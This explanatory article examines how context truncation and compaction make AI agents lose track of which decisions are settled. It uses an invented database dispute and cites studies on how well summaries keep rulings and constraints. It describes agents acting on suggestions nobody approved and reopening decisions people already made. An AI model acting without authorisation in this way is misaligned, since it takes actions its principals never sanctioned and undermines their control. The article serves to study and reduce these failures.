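# How AI agents lose track of which decisions are settled when their context is shortened

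## What does it mean for an agent to lose a decision's status?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and works through many steps to complete a task people have set. It works from a transcript of people's messages, its own replies and the results its tools return. On a long task the transcript outgrows what the model can read at once, so software shortens it, often many times. Much of what people decide during the task may be recorded only in the transcript. After a shortening, the agent may still have the name of the option somebody picked but no record that the choice is settled, so it asks again. Sometimes the shortened text instead presents a suggestion that nobody approved as an instruction, and the agent carries it out. In both cases the text has lost the decision's *status*, meaning whether a choice is proposed, open, settled, superseded (replaced by a later decision on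 the same question) or withdrawn.

In *How we solved the agent memory problem*, Svale describes sessions with coding agents that go well for an hour or two, after which the agents lose track of earlier decisions and ask questions the user has already answered. Svale is a co-founder of Sanity and was presenting the company's own memory tool. The account is decent evidence that this happens, but it contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often.

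### How software shortens a transcript

A language model keeps no memory of a task between steps. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs another. Anything about the task that should affect the next step must therefore be in the input every time. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. OpenAI's developer guide *Context Engineering* (2025) put it at 272,000 input tokens for GPT-5. Tirmazi and colleagues give a million for Claude Fable 5, a later model from Anthropic.

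The *harness* is the software that runs the model's tools and selects the text the model receives at each step. It sends the transcript to the model, which replies with a request to read a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. One user message can set off dozens of these rounds, and a single test run can return a lot of text. The harness has to shorten the transcript before the context window is full, because models recall information less accurately as the input grows. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this effect, which engineers call context rot.

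*Truncation* drops older parts of the transcript without replacing them. The version in OpenAI's guide keeps the last few user messages and everything that followed them, and the guide warns that important earlier decisions can be lost once they fall outside that range. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that the oldest content can disappear without notice. An early decision is lost entirely, along with the argument that led to it.

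*Compaction* replaces the older transcript with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, and the agent continues from there. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode, all widely used agent products, rely mostly on some form of it. The harness normally triggers compaction based on a token count. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found only one product, Cline, that leaves the timing to the model. Token-based timing doesn't depend on what people are discussing, so compaction can happen in the middle of an argument, just before somebody settles it or just after.

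The full transcript usually still exists in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary from 800,000 tokens of stored history would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes per query at Fable 5's prices and speed. Deployed agents therefore carry the compacted text forward, and each new compaction summarizes text that includes the previous summary. Anything a summary omits stays missing from later ones unless something outside the summary restores it.

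### The database example

The following example is invented and does not come from any experiment. Maya and Tom are working with one agent on a web service. Maya has the authority to make decisions, and Tom advises. The agent compares two databases and recommends A, but Tom prefers B. The agent objects that moving the existing data to B will be expensive. Maya chooses B and says the decision is final unless running costs exceed $5,000 a month.

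Hours later, the harness compacts the transcript. The summary has two sentences about the database: "Database: compared A and B, going with B. Migration cost is a concern." When the agent next works on the database, it tells Maya that moving to B will be expensive and asks her which database to use.

That summary is accurate and even names the right database, but it omits the *ruling*, the statement by which a principal with authority settles a question. A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions the agent acts on. In its document on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic applies the term to itself, to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and to users, and generally extends trust in that order. Maya and Tom are both users, however, so that ranking doesn't put Maya above Tom. Her right to decide rests on something said early in the transcript, which compaction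 can remove as easily as anything else.

### The parts of a decision

Tirmazi and colleagues treat a transcript as a set of indivisible items, such as error messages, instructions and design decisions, and ask which ones a summary keeps. In their example, a coding agent has chosen a fix for a bug. If compaction keeps the test results but drops the fix, the agent may fail to apply it. Treating items as indivisible is a reasonable simplification for proving theorems about how much a summary can hold, but it leaves out the case at issue here, in which a summary keeps only part of a decision.

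In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) describes the same problem in organisations. Brandes argues that they tend to keep the evidence and the outcome, but less often the step between them, in which somebody applied a rule to some material within certain limits. Later readers then interpret the outcome too broadly, taking "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use". To find out what a record needs, Brandes proposes removing one answer from it while leaving all the others, then checking whether a reader can still explain the decision's status, tell how far it reaches, re-derive it and challenge it. The paper does not test agents, and the records in its main experiment are synthetic, so the argument applies to agents only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because an agent after compaction is like a reader who was not present for the decision and has little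 besides the record.

Put to Maya's ruling, the removal test gives six parts.

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Database B | The agent has no option to work from |
| Its status | Settled, and final | B reads like a current leaning |
| Who made it | Maya, who may decide | B could be Tom's preference or the agent's own idea |
| Its scope | The database for this service | The agent applies B to another project, or only to a test system |
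| Its reasons | Maya had the migration cost in front of her and chose B anyway | The old objection looks like a new one |
| What would justify reopening it | Running costs above $5,000 a month | The agent stays silent when costs pass the limit, or raises the matter when they have not |

An agent can lose any of the last five and still keep the choice. Scope is perhaps the easiest to lose, since a single word seems to cover it. In one of Brandes's synthetic records, a campaign team asks to use an advertising image on a landing page and in paid social media. The reviewers allow it only on the landing page, unaltered, in three countries, for six months. A summary that reduces this to "image released" keeps the outcome but omits the limits the reviewers set.

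Unlike the other information about a decision, its reasons can be lost while the decision stays settled. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* lists the reasoning behind previous decisions among the things a summary can remove. Without that reasoning, an agent can't tell an objection that was already heard and overruled from one that nobody has considered, so raising the overruled one again is reasonable given the text the agent has.

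The reopening condition has a counterpart in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026), which deals with choices that people will act on later while news keeps arriving. For each decision, a model writes "watch conditions", the kinds of notice that should cause somebody to revisit it. The model that later reviews the choice is told to ignore unrelated news and to keep the original option if it remains best. Maya's $5,000 limit serves the same purpose in half a sentence, but it is awkward to summarise. Anthropic's engineering guide warns that compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later, and a cost limit looks unimportant until the bill arrives.

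Harnesses' instructions to the summarising model mostly cover what was decided, rather than the decision's status. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the compaction prompt of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt calls for a summary of progress and "key decisions made", constraints and user preferences, and remaining work. It has no instruction to record who made a decision, whether it is final or what would reopen it. A capable model may well include these details anyway, but how often it does would have to be measured.

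### Reopening and false settlement

*Reopening* means treating a settled decision as open. The agent may ask again, propose the rejected option, or repeat an overruled objection. In the example, it asks again and repeats the objection. This wastes work and makes the principal decide twice. Anthropic's document on Claude's behaviour says that checking in or asking clarifying questions more than a simple task requires makes the model annoying and less useful. But it also says Claude should ask where there is genuine ambiguity. The ambiguity after this compaction is genuine, so the agent's question is a sensible response to a bad summary.

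A less obvious problem is that the second answer may differ from the first even though no fact about databases has changed. Maya may have forgotten her reasons by then and, with only the objection in front of her, choose A. Or Tom may answer because he happens to be at the keyboard, and the agent, with no record of who was entitled to decide, accepts his answer.

*False settlement* means treating a proposal, a guess or an open question as if a principal had decided it. Suppose the harness had compacted the transcript earlier, after Tom stated his preference but before Maya replied, and the summary read "Database: B". The agent would then start moving the data without authorisation. Maya's later choice of B would not justify this, because she had not yet made it and the agent could not have known that she would. She would also not yet have set her $5,000 limit.

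Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested what an agent does with a claim that has lost its source. They studied persistent memory, the notes an agent stores for later tasks, and did not test the compaction of a running transcript. They built pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a suggestion by the assistant that the user never adopted. They then gave seven models a note containing the claim without its source, along with a task that called for using it. The models took the action in 50.3% of the cases where nobody had authorised it and 49.4% of the cases where the user had, since without the source they had almost nothing to tell the two situations apart. The researchers wrote the stripped notes themselves, so these figures measure the effect of losing the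 source, not how often compaction loses it.

A false settlement also keeps the usual safeguards from working. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act on an unclear instruction. Each claim that the action relies on must meet one of three conditions: the agent's observations show that it is true, the user has decided it, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. An agent that reads "Database: B" as Maya's decision will take the second condition as met, and nothing in its text gives it a reason to ask her or to disclose anything. When an agent reopens a settled decision, Maya at least sees the question, but she may learn of a false settlement only from the migrated data.

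Treating an open decision as settled is usually more dangerous than reopening a settled one, but the stakes depend on the action. A wrongly assumed file name takes a minute to change, whereas an agent that stops overnight to ask a question Maya answered at noon can delay the work by a day.

### Contesting a ruling that the agent still has

An agent may also have the whole ruling in its context and disagree with it. It might write that Maya has ruled for B, that it still doesn't expect the migration to be worth it, and that it is going ahead with B. This is neither of the two errors, because the agent treats the decision as settled even while calling it a poor one. Anthropic's document allows this. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still respect the user's wishes.

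The two kinds of message can look much the same to Maya, since both complain about migration cost. She can tell them apart by reading the text the model received. If the ruling is missing, the repeated objection isn't evidence that the agent resists being overruled, and a better summary would probably have prevented it. If the ruling is there and the agent argues against it, better summaries won't help. The model may also have received the ruling but failed to use it, an expected effect of context rot in a long input. And if running costs have reached $6,000, an agent that raises the question is doing exactly what Maya's ruling says.

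Complaints about agents that keep asking the same question therefore need careful interpretation. Svale plausibly blames summarisation for the lost decisions, but does not reproduce the compacted text the agents were working from, so readers cannot check whether the earlier answers were missing from it or the agents overlooked them.

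## How does a settled decision come to look open again?

An agent can treat Maya's ruling as open for three reasons. The ruling may still be in the text the model receives but have less influence than the much longer argument that came before it. Truncation may have removed the ruling. Or a summary may have kept the subject of the decision and left out the ruling.

### The ruling is in the transcript but carries little weight

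The argument about databases might take up twenty messages in Maya's transcript, and her ruling only one. Context rot makes one message among so many harder to recall, and its position also matters. Tirmazi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others, in which models were less accurate when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input. A ruling from the first hour of a long session ends up in the middle, with the argument before it and hours of work after it. The models in that study are several generations old, so the size of the drop may be different for current models.

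Language models draw on earlier text through *attention*, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* measured these weights in coding agents. In one session, blocks of text making up 10% of the history received 65% of the attention. A short message can receive a lot of attention per token, so this concentration doesn't by itself put a short ruling at a disadvantage. But the newest request also affects where attention goes. When the researchers kept the history of 32 tasks fixed and changed only the request, asking about a different file shifted 10.1% of the attention on average, while rewording the same request shifted 5.3%. A request about the database may therefore shift attention towards earlier text about the database, which in Maya's transcript is mostly argument. This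 is an inference, because the researchers didn't look at rulings.

The same paper has stronger evidence that old text can do harm even when the user's words are still in the context. Its method, RECAP, gives the model only part of the history, nominally 10% of the text but always including every user message and the latest edit to each file. The researchers tried it on the coding tasks of Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark in which the user reveals the requirements over several turns. Accuracy was higher than with the full history, by 19.8 points for one model and 41.2 for the other. Since every user message stayed in, the gain must have come from leaving out other text, mainly the models' own earlier replies. Perhaps a model that answers too early keeps building on that answer as long as it can see it, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

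The agent's case for A is also its own earlier output, so it could plausibly keep influencing the agent after Maya has ruled. The evidence is indirect, though. In Lost-in-Conversation, later messages add requirements but don't overrule anyone. Both models were small and open, with 20 and 30 billion parameters. On a second benchmark, with longer tasks in code repositories, RECAP roughly halved the history and left the quality of the work about the same.

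Panaversity, an online course, illustrates this with a session that has used 170,000 of its 200,000 tokens. Claude has started repeating earlier suggestions and has forgotten that the user discussed and rejected one of the designs. The session is a teaching example, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real users.

### Truncation removes the ruling but leaves the question

Some truncation schemes protect the opening of the transcript, where people usually set the task. One is an option in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models and agents. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, each time the transcript approaches the limit, this option keeps all system and input messages and, by default, the newest 80% of the conversation.

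Suppose the transcript reaches the limit at 100 messages of equal length, not counting the protected ones. The argument about databases fills messages 21 to 40, and message 41 is Maya's ruling. The first trim removes messages 1 to 20. Once the transcript has grown back to 100 messages, the second trim removes the argument, which leaves Maya's ruling as the oldest unprotected message. The third trim removes the ruling. But Inspect never trims Maya's opening message, so if that message asked the agent to help choose a database, the agent can still see the request but no longer sees her ruling.

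Dropping the middle of the transcript makes a settled decision look open again even faster. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a mode of OpenAI's Assistants API that removes middle messages until the rest fit a token budget. Traces of Maya's decision to use option B may survive outside the transcript, for instance as code written for B. But half-finished code for B looks the same whether Maya had settled on B or the agent was only trying it out.

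A harness can mark where it has truncated the context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that clears the oldest tool results first and replaces each with a placeholder, so the model can see that something was there. If harnesses did the same for conversation, an agent that found a placeholder where the database discussion had been could ask Maya whether she had already decided. Without the placeholder, the agent has no reason to suspect that a decision exists.

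Clearing tool results has its own risk when people make decisions outside the chat. If Maya recorded her ruling in a project ticket and the agent read the ticket through a tool, the ruling can be cleared along with other old tool results. The agent could read the ticket again, but only if it identifies the ticket as relevant.

### A summary keeps the subject and drops the ruling

Decisions are hard to summarise partly because people often don't state them in full. *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an invented exchange among people designing a television remote control. The project manager asks what colour the removable cover should be. The industrial designer suggests raspberry, lime and blueberry, plus black for people who don't like colour. Two colleagues agree, and the project manager closes with "OK. Let's go with that."

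Anybody reading the exchange can see that the group has made a decision, but no single line contains it. The designer suggests the colours, and the manager later accepts them without naming them. If the two colleagues had argued for a different set of colours, the manager's same words could have accepted that set instead. A summariser therefore has to connect several lines before it can shorten them. One that only picks out informative passages will take the list of colours and skip the manager's five-word acknowledgement, which looks like filler.

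Keeping the user's messages word for word solves only part of this. *Persistent Context Graphs* describes Codex as keeping the user's earlier instructions alongside a summary. If Maya had written "OK, let's go with that," the harness would keep her words, but the proposal she was answering would survive only if the summary covered it. Tom's "I'd go with B" is also a user message, so it would stay too, and it states a choice more clearly than Maya's message does.

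A settled question can also differ from an open one by only a word or two, which barely affects the usual automatic scores for summaries. ROUGE, a standard score, counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. In an example from Rennard and colleagues, the reference sentence describes a remote control with a partly spongy casing. ROUGE would score a version with a casing made of broccoli above an accurate paraphrase in different words. By the same measure, "leaning towards B" is a fairly good match for "going with B".

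### Three faulty summaries of Maya's ruling

The summaries below are invented, like the case itself. Each could pass a quick check, since nearly everything in them is true.

> I compared databases A and B. A is easier to adopt, while B needs an expensive data migration. Tom prefers B. The next step is to set up the database.

This summary omits Maya's entire decision, including which option she chose. It covers the transcript roughly in proportion to length, so it spends three sentences on the twenty messages of argument and leaves out her single message. The agent still has its own reasons for A and Tom's preference for B. It will probably ask which option to use, and it may well recommend A again.

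> Maya approved B. Schema work in progress.

This summary keeps the choice and who made it, so the agent won't ask which database to use. But it omits that Maya knew about the migration cost when she chose. When the agent comes to move the data, it will report that cost to her as news. The summary also omits the $5,000 limit, so the agent will have no reason to mention running costs if they reach $6,000.

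> The user chose B over A despite the migration cost. Final unless costs get too high.

This summary is the best of the three, because it records that the decision is final and that somebody overruled the objection. But "the user" could be Maya or Tom. If Tom later writes that he no longer likes B, the agent may think the decider has changed her mind. The last clause is a worse problem, because it widens Maya's limit from monthly running costs to costs in general. An agent that finds the migration expensive, which was the overruled objection, can now reasonably conclude that the condition for reopening the decision has been met.

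### What compaction prompts call for

The instructions given to the summarising model have some influence on which of these summaries it writes. The table compares four published prompts.

| Compaction prompt | What it lists | Where Maya's ruling would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, July 2025 | The objective, "key instructions or design decisions given by the user", main code actions | Under the user's decisions |
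| Codex CLI, later version | Progress and "key decisions made", constraints and preferences, remaining work, critical data | Under decisions, along with the agent's own |
| Claude API default | "the state, next steps, learnings etc." | Wherever the model sees fit |
| Inspect default | Task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps, context to preserve | Perhaps under context to preserve |

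Codex's prompt became less specific about who decides. The earlier version, which the developer aibrahim-oai (2025) added along with Codex's command for compacting a session, described the decisions as the user's. The later wording would cover any decision, including the many small choices a coding agent makes itself, such as file layout or which library function to call. A summariser can list these next to Maya's ruling without marking the difference. The later prompt also has no place for rejected options, so option A can disappear from the record, and then nothing stops the agent from proposing it again.

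It is unclear how many Codex sessions use that text. Vaughan (2026), in *Context Compaction Showdown*, reports that it applies only to models outside OpenAI's Codex family, while the Codex models go through a server that returns an encrypted summary. Tirmazi and colleagues, who studied Codex's source code, describe a single mechanism for every model. Vaughan's account is a personal blog post that relies partly on another developer's reverse engineering. That developer found the hidden prompts close to the known ones, and if that finding is right, the disagreement matters little here.

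The Claude API's default summary prompt, as quoted in Anthropic's *Compaction* in spring 2026, doesn't mention decisions. It calls for anything that would help the agent make progress on the task, including the state, next steps and learnings. A good summariser may include a settled decision because it helps with the task, but a decision doesn't obviously fit any of those three categories. Developers can supply their own prompt, and Anthropic's sample focuses on "code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions". Custom text replaces the default completely, so a developer who copies the sample gains a mention of decisions but loses the request for next steps. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, which covers a newer version of the service, suggests writing a prompt when the default summary "drops something a later turn needs", but the developer has to notice the loss first.

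If the developer has given the agent a memory tool, Inspect warns the agent shortly before compaction to save important information to files. UK AISI lists "key decisions" first among its examples of such information. The agent may therefore record a decision in a file even though the summary prompt has no heading for decisions, but it has to choose what to write about the decision.

One example prompt in Anthropic's collection of sample code comes closer to Maya's case. Before summarising, the model has to consider a list of questions, including "Did the user correct or redirect the assistant at any point?" In answering that question, the model would identify the overruled recommendation for A, but the question doesn't distinguish a final ruling from a passing correction.

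GitHub's documentation lists "minor decisions made early in a long conversation" among the details that compaction in its Copilot CLI agent may lose. Compaction keeps the original user instructions and the current to-do list. If the agent chose a database but never ticked off "choose a database", the list will still show the choice as unfinished.

Capable models often record more than the prompt lists. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) prints two successive summaries that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote under the default prompt while handling five customer-support tickets. The first notes that the help articles have no "shipping" category and that the agent searched the nearest available one instead. It also records that a customer received the wrong item and that the draft reply promised the logistics team would arrange the correct one. The second summary still mentions the missing category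 and the wrong item but omits the workaround and the promise, so both problems look unresolved.

Both summaries, however, record every finished ticket as "Marked complete", perhaps because the task instructions named completion as a step. This was a single demonstration with an unusually low compaction threshold. The lost details did not affect the rest of the agent's work because no remaining ticket needed them.

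### Why an overruled objection comes back

The objection can return even if the summary leaves it out. The agent first objected to B because of facts such as how much data the service holds and what format it is in, and those facts are still in the files. When the agent opens the files to plan the migration, the same model receives much the same information as before, but without the ruling. Nothing in the input counts against the objection, so the model is likely to reach the same view, though its outputs vary from run to run.

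A summary that records only "Database: B" and leaves out the argument can therefore be worse than a longer one at keeping the decision settled. The summary has to include the objection, and the fact that Maya heard it and chose B anyway, to prevent the agent from raising it again.

A software bug in spring 2026 gave some idea of what happens when an agent loses its reasons but keeps almost everything else. The models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write out reasoning before they act. The harness normally keeps this reasoning in the history so the model can later see why it made an edit or called a tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. The harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of the bug,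 it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

The bug left users' messages intact, and the agent kept working, but Anthropic writes that it did so "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Anthropic attributes the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported to the bug, which engineers fixed on 10 April after taking more than a week to find the cause. This fits the idea that an agent without its earlier reasons reconsiders things it has already worked through. However, the incident doesn't isolate the bug's effect, because Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort for the same two models from 4 March to 7 April, which may have caused some of the complaints.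 Anthropic also didn't count how often agents reopened decisions.

Some tools deliberately remove old reasoning, such as Inspect's "edit" strategy. When a transcript nears the limit, it removes the reasoning from all but the latest assistant turn by default, and then all but the last three tool results. If Maya's ruling was just "OK, let's go with that", the agent may have worked out what she meant only in its reasoning. The edit would then remove that interpretation and leave only her message.

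### The summariser can't see the next question

Better prompts help when the developer knows what the agent will need, but Tirmazi and colleagues study what is possible when nobody knows. They model a single compaction as a game in three moves. First, an opponent fixes the transcript, a set of items that each have a size. The compaction algorithm then commits to an output no larger than a budget *B*. Finally, a query arrives, and the algorithm has to answer it from that output alone. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, and the error is 1 minus the score.

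The game has two versions. In the Context Selection Game, the algorithm must keep a subset of the original items with a total size of at most *B*, as in truncation. In the Context Generation Game, it can write any message of length *B* or less. One function, the condenser, writes the message, and another, the interpreter, uses it to answer the query. When a harness uses a model to summarise, the summarising call is the condenser and the agent's next model call is the interpreter.

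The main theorem equates the generation game with a well-studied problem called one-way communication. In that problem, Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing the question, and Bob must use it to answer. The smallest budget that keeps a summary's error at or below ε is exactly the smallest number of bits Alice must send for Bob to do equally well. The proof is short because the condenser does the same job as Alice and the interpreter does the same job as Bob. The theorem is useful because mathematicians already know how many bits Alice must send for many kinds of question.

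Some questions can be answered reliably only from a very long summary. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has recorded which software packages a project uses, and a user then asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since the list could name any package, the summary must be about as long as the full record to guarantee a correct answer. By analogy, if Maya might ask about any detail of any ruling, a short summary will sometimes lack the detail she needs, however well someone writes it.

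A plain record of what is settled takes much less space. The paper proves that for a known set of *n* possible items, where *n* is a power of two, a generated message can record exactly which ones are present in *n* bits, using one yes or no for each. Any selection method needs *n* log₂ *n* bits to do this without error. For 1,024 items, that is 1,024 bits against 10,240. The saving depends on the writer and the reader sharing the same list of items. If they shared a list of the project's open questions, one bit per question would show whether somebody had settled it. Recording who decided, why, and the $5,000 limit would take another sentence or two. So the theory doesn't imply that compaction has to lose decision status, at least when the number of decisions is modest and the need for their status is known when the summary is written.

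That knowledge doesn't guarantee a good summary. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a record of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were in the set. The answers were wrong almost as often as random guesses would be. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, did much better in the same space. The result shows that a model's summary can fall far short of what its size allows, but it is weak evidence of how well the service would keep Maya's rulings, because a project has far fewer than 15,000 of them.

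A summary is also more likely to omit details that the agent will rarely need. Suppose the harness compacts the transcript while the agent is working on the login page, and the summary has room for one more line. The agent will need the command that builds the project in perhaps thirty of its next hundred steps, and the $5,000 limit in one. A summariser that minimises its average error should keep the command. The paper makes the general point that an algorithm with a low average error can still do badly on a rare case. The step that needs Maya's limit is such a case, and omitting the limit could cost her thousands of dollars a month.

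The theorems cover one compaction, and how quickly errors build up over many is an open problem. OpenAI's Codex warns that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". The theorems also don't account for computing ability. No model can recover an answer from a summary too small to hold it, but a language model may be unable to use the answer even when the summary is large enough. Finally, the theorems assume that the query doesn't depend on the summary, but in practice it often does. For example, a bad summary leads the agent to ask Maya which database she wants, and her reply shapes what comes next.

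RECAP avoids one of these assumptions by keeping the full history in storage and choosing what to show the model only after the user's next request arrives, so text it left out earlier can come back. The RECAP paper notes that a new request may "revisit an earlier decision". But the agent can also reopen a decision that the request never mentioned. Suppose Maya asks the agent to make the service handle twice the traffic, and ten steps later the agent gets to the database. It is still working with the text RECAP selected based on her request, because that selection stays fixed until the agent has finished. The selection would include her ruling, since RECAP keeps every user message, but it might leave out the proposal she was answering.

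## How much of what was decided survives compaction?

No published study seems to measure how often agents reopen decisions that a principal has settled, though one may exist because research on compaction is growing quickly. The closest experiments measure things that only partly resemble keeping a decision settled, such as whether a summary preserves a user's standing instructions or whether the agent still completes its task.

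In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through search, coding and office tasks, replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long, and had an agent continue from there. A model then labelled what the agent did after the summary. The agent reopened a resolved question in 30.1% of the failed runs where that label could apply. But these questions came up in the agent's own work, such as whether a school matched a clue, and no person had ruled on them. All the labelled runs had gone through compaction, so the figure doesn't show how much reopening would have happened without it.

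Most of that reopening probably had a cause other than a missing answer. In the same analysis, 3.6% of the runs that ran out of steps had a summary that dropped or reopened something the agent had already resolved. None of the other failures had this error. Agents can also reopen a question with no compaction in between. In one run, the agent ruled out a school in its second step, and twenty steps later it submitted an answer that depended on that school.

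Anecdotes from users, such as Svale's, can't be used to estimate a rate either, because people write about agents that propose a rejected option again but rarely about agents that remember the rejection.

### Asking the agent about past decisions

Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) tests, among other things, whether an agent can recall past decisions after its context is shortened. Factory sells a coding agent, and the post compares the company's summariser with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, using 36,611 messages from real software projects whose users had opted in. At hundreds of points in these sessions, Factory shortened the same history with all three methods and asked four questions of an agent that had only the shortened version. The questions covered a fact from earlier in the session, the files the agent had changed, what to do next, and a past decision. The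 sample decision question, about a data store called Redis, is "We discussed options for the Redis issue. What did we decide?"

GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six dimensions without being told which method each one came from. Factory's method scored 3.70 overall, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's 3.35.

Factory doesn't publish a separate score for the decision questions. The closest is the continuity dimension, where one of the three criteria is whether the agent remembers the reasons for earlier decisions. The methods nearly tie there, at 3.80, 3.67 and 3.77. The post describes the overall scores as unweighted averages of the six dimensions, but averaging the published dimension scores gives 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72 instead, perhaps because some dimensions didn't apply to some questions. The ranking stays the same with these averages, though Factory's lead shrinks.

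Even a good score on the decision questions would not show that an agent can handle settled decisions in ordinary work. An agent asked "What did we decide?" can infer that a decision exists, but when Maya just asks it to set up the database, it has to recognise that somebody has already chosen one. An agent whose summary contains only "Database: B" could also answer correctly without knowing who chose B or what would justify reopening the choice.

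Factory credits much of its lead to the way it updates summaries. Its method keeps one summary with sections for the user's intent, file changes, decisions and next steps. When the transcript needs shortening, a model summarises only the newly removed part and merges the result into the existing summary. Anthropic's method, as Factory describes it, regenerates the full summary every time. A line recording Maya's ruling would then be rewritten at each compaction, so ten compactions give ten chances to drop or reword it. With incremental updates, the line should stay the same unless a merge alters it.

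That is a plausible advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the three products also differ in their prompts, section headings and output length. A summary that keeps old entries will also keep wrong ones, including a ruling that Maya has since replaced.

### How often summaries keep a standing instruction

Standing instructions are easier to test than decisions. Researchers can insert an instruction into a transcript and check whether the summary still contains it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with 15 *side constraints*, a user's standing instructions on how a task may be done. One of them tells the agent to draft emails but leave sending them to the user. In the main experiment, they added a constraint to the first user message of a transcript of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the transcript, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the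 constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints survived.

That average covers results from 0% to 98%. It includes two methods that don't write summaries, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes individual tokens, and both lost nearly every constraint. Open models that did write summaries kept between 0% and 36% of constraints, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of transcript. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, tested on transcripts about twice as long, did much better with a prompt that has a heading for constraints, keeping 98% in web-research transcripts and 88% in tool-use transcripts, but only 7% in chats.

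Each chat transcript consists of many separate conversations joined together, more than a hundred at the standard length. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last. Maya's ruling belongs to a single project, so the research and tool-use transcripts are probably a better guide to whether it would survive compaction.

The open models' summaries were also very short, at roughly 350 to 860 tokens for 100,000 tokens of history. The same models wrote summaries almost as long for 10,000 tokens of history, where retention in tool-use transcripts reached about 90%. Products may allow longer summaries. Factory puts Anthropic's at 7,000 to 12,000 characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens.

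Constraints were more likely to survive if the user had stated them recently. With one open model and the tool-use transcripts, 36% of constraints in the first user message survived, compared with 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the most recent message. This differs from the finding of Liu and others that models have most trouble with information in the middle of a long input. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is explained by distance from the summarising instruction, which comes at the very end. When they halved the length of the transcript, survival rose to 59% for the first message and barely changed for the last, at 81%. On this evidence, a ruling from the first hour of a session is less likely to survive compaction at the end of the day than a recent one.

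Inserted constraints are somewhat artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, using transcripts of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked. A decision that the agent keeps mentioning would also be more likely to survive.

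*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found much higher retention in real sessions between people and coding agents. The researchers took 44 compacted sessions and had a model extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge. Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. The real sessions used Claude Code, whereas Wang and colleagues relied mainly on open models. The constraints in the real sessions concerned the work in progress, and they counted as kept if the summary clearly implied them. For somebody using a current coding product on one project, 81% is probably closer to the true rate than 17%.

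Summaries of the real sessions lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent may do or change. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing the limits.

Maya's ruling contains both a specification of what to build (the service will use database B) and an instruction on how to work (the choice is final unless running costs exceed $5,000 a month). The second part tells the agent when to raise the matter. If decisions behave like constraints, summaries will usually keep her choice, but they will lose its status several times as often as they lose the choice itself. This analogy is fairly weak, because the sample contained only 39 instructions on how to work. But it fits the case where an agent knows which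 database was chosen and still asks which one to use.

### What happens over many compactions

A long task can involve dozens of compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked three rules through repeated compactions in ProgramBench. In this benchmark, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. The rules forbid copying the program and accessing the internet, and they require an original implementation. They appear once, in the first user message, and each compaction replaces the whole history, including that message, with a summary. The summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

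The summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

This is slower than the first loss would suggest. Suppose that every compaction gave each remaining rule the same one-in-three chance of disappearing, whatever had happened before. After ten compactions the share left would be

(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017,

or under 2%. In fact 1.07 of the three rules remained, about 36%. Rules that survive the first summary therefore tend to persist. There is a plausible reason for this. The first summariser has to find the rule in a very long transcript, but later ones find it in a short summary, already written out as something to carry forward.

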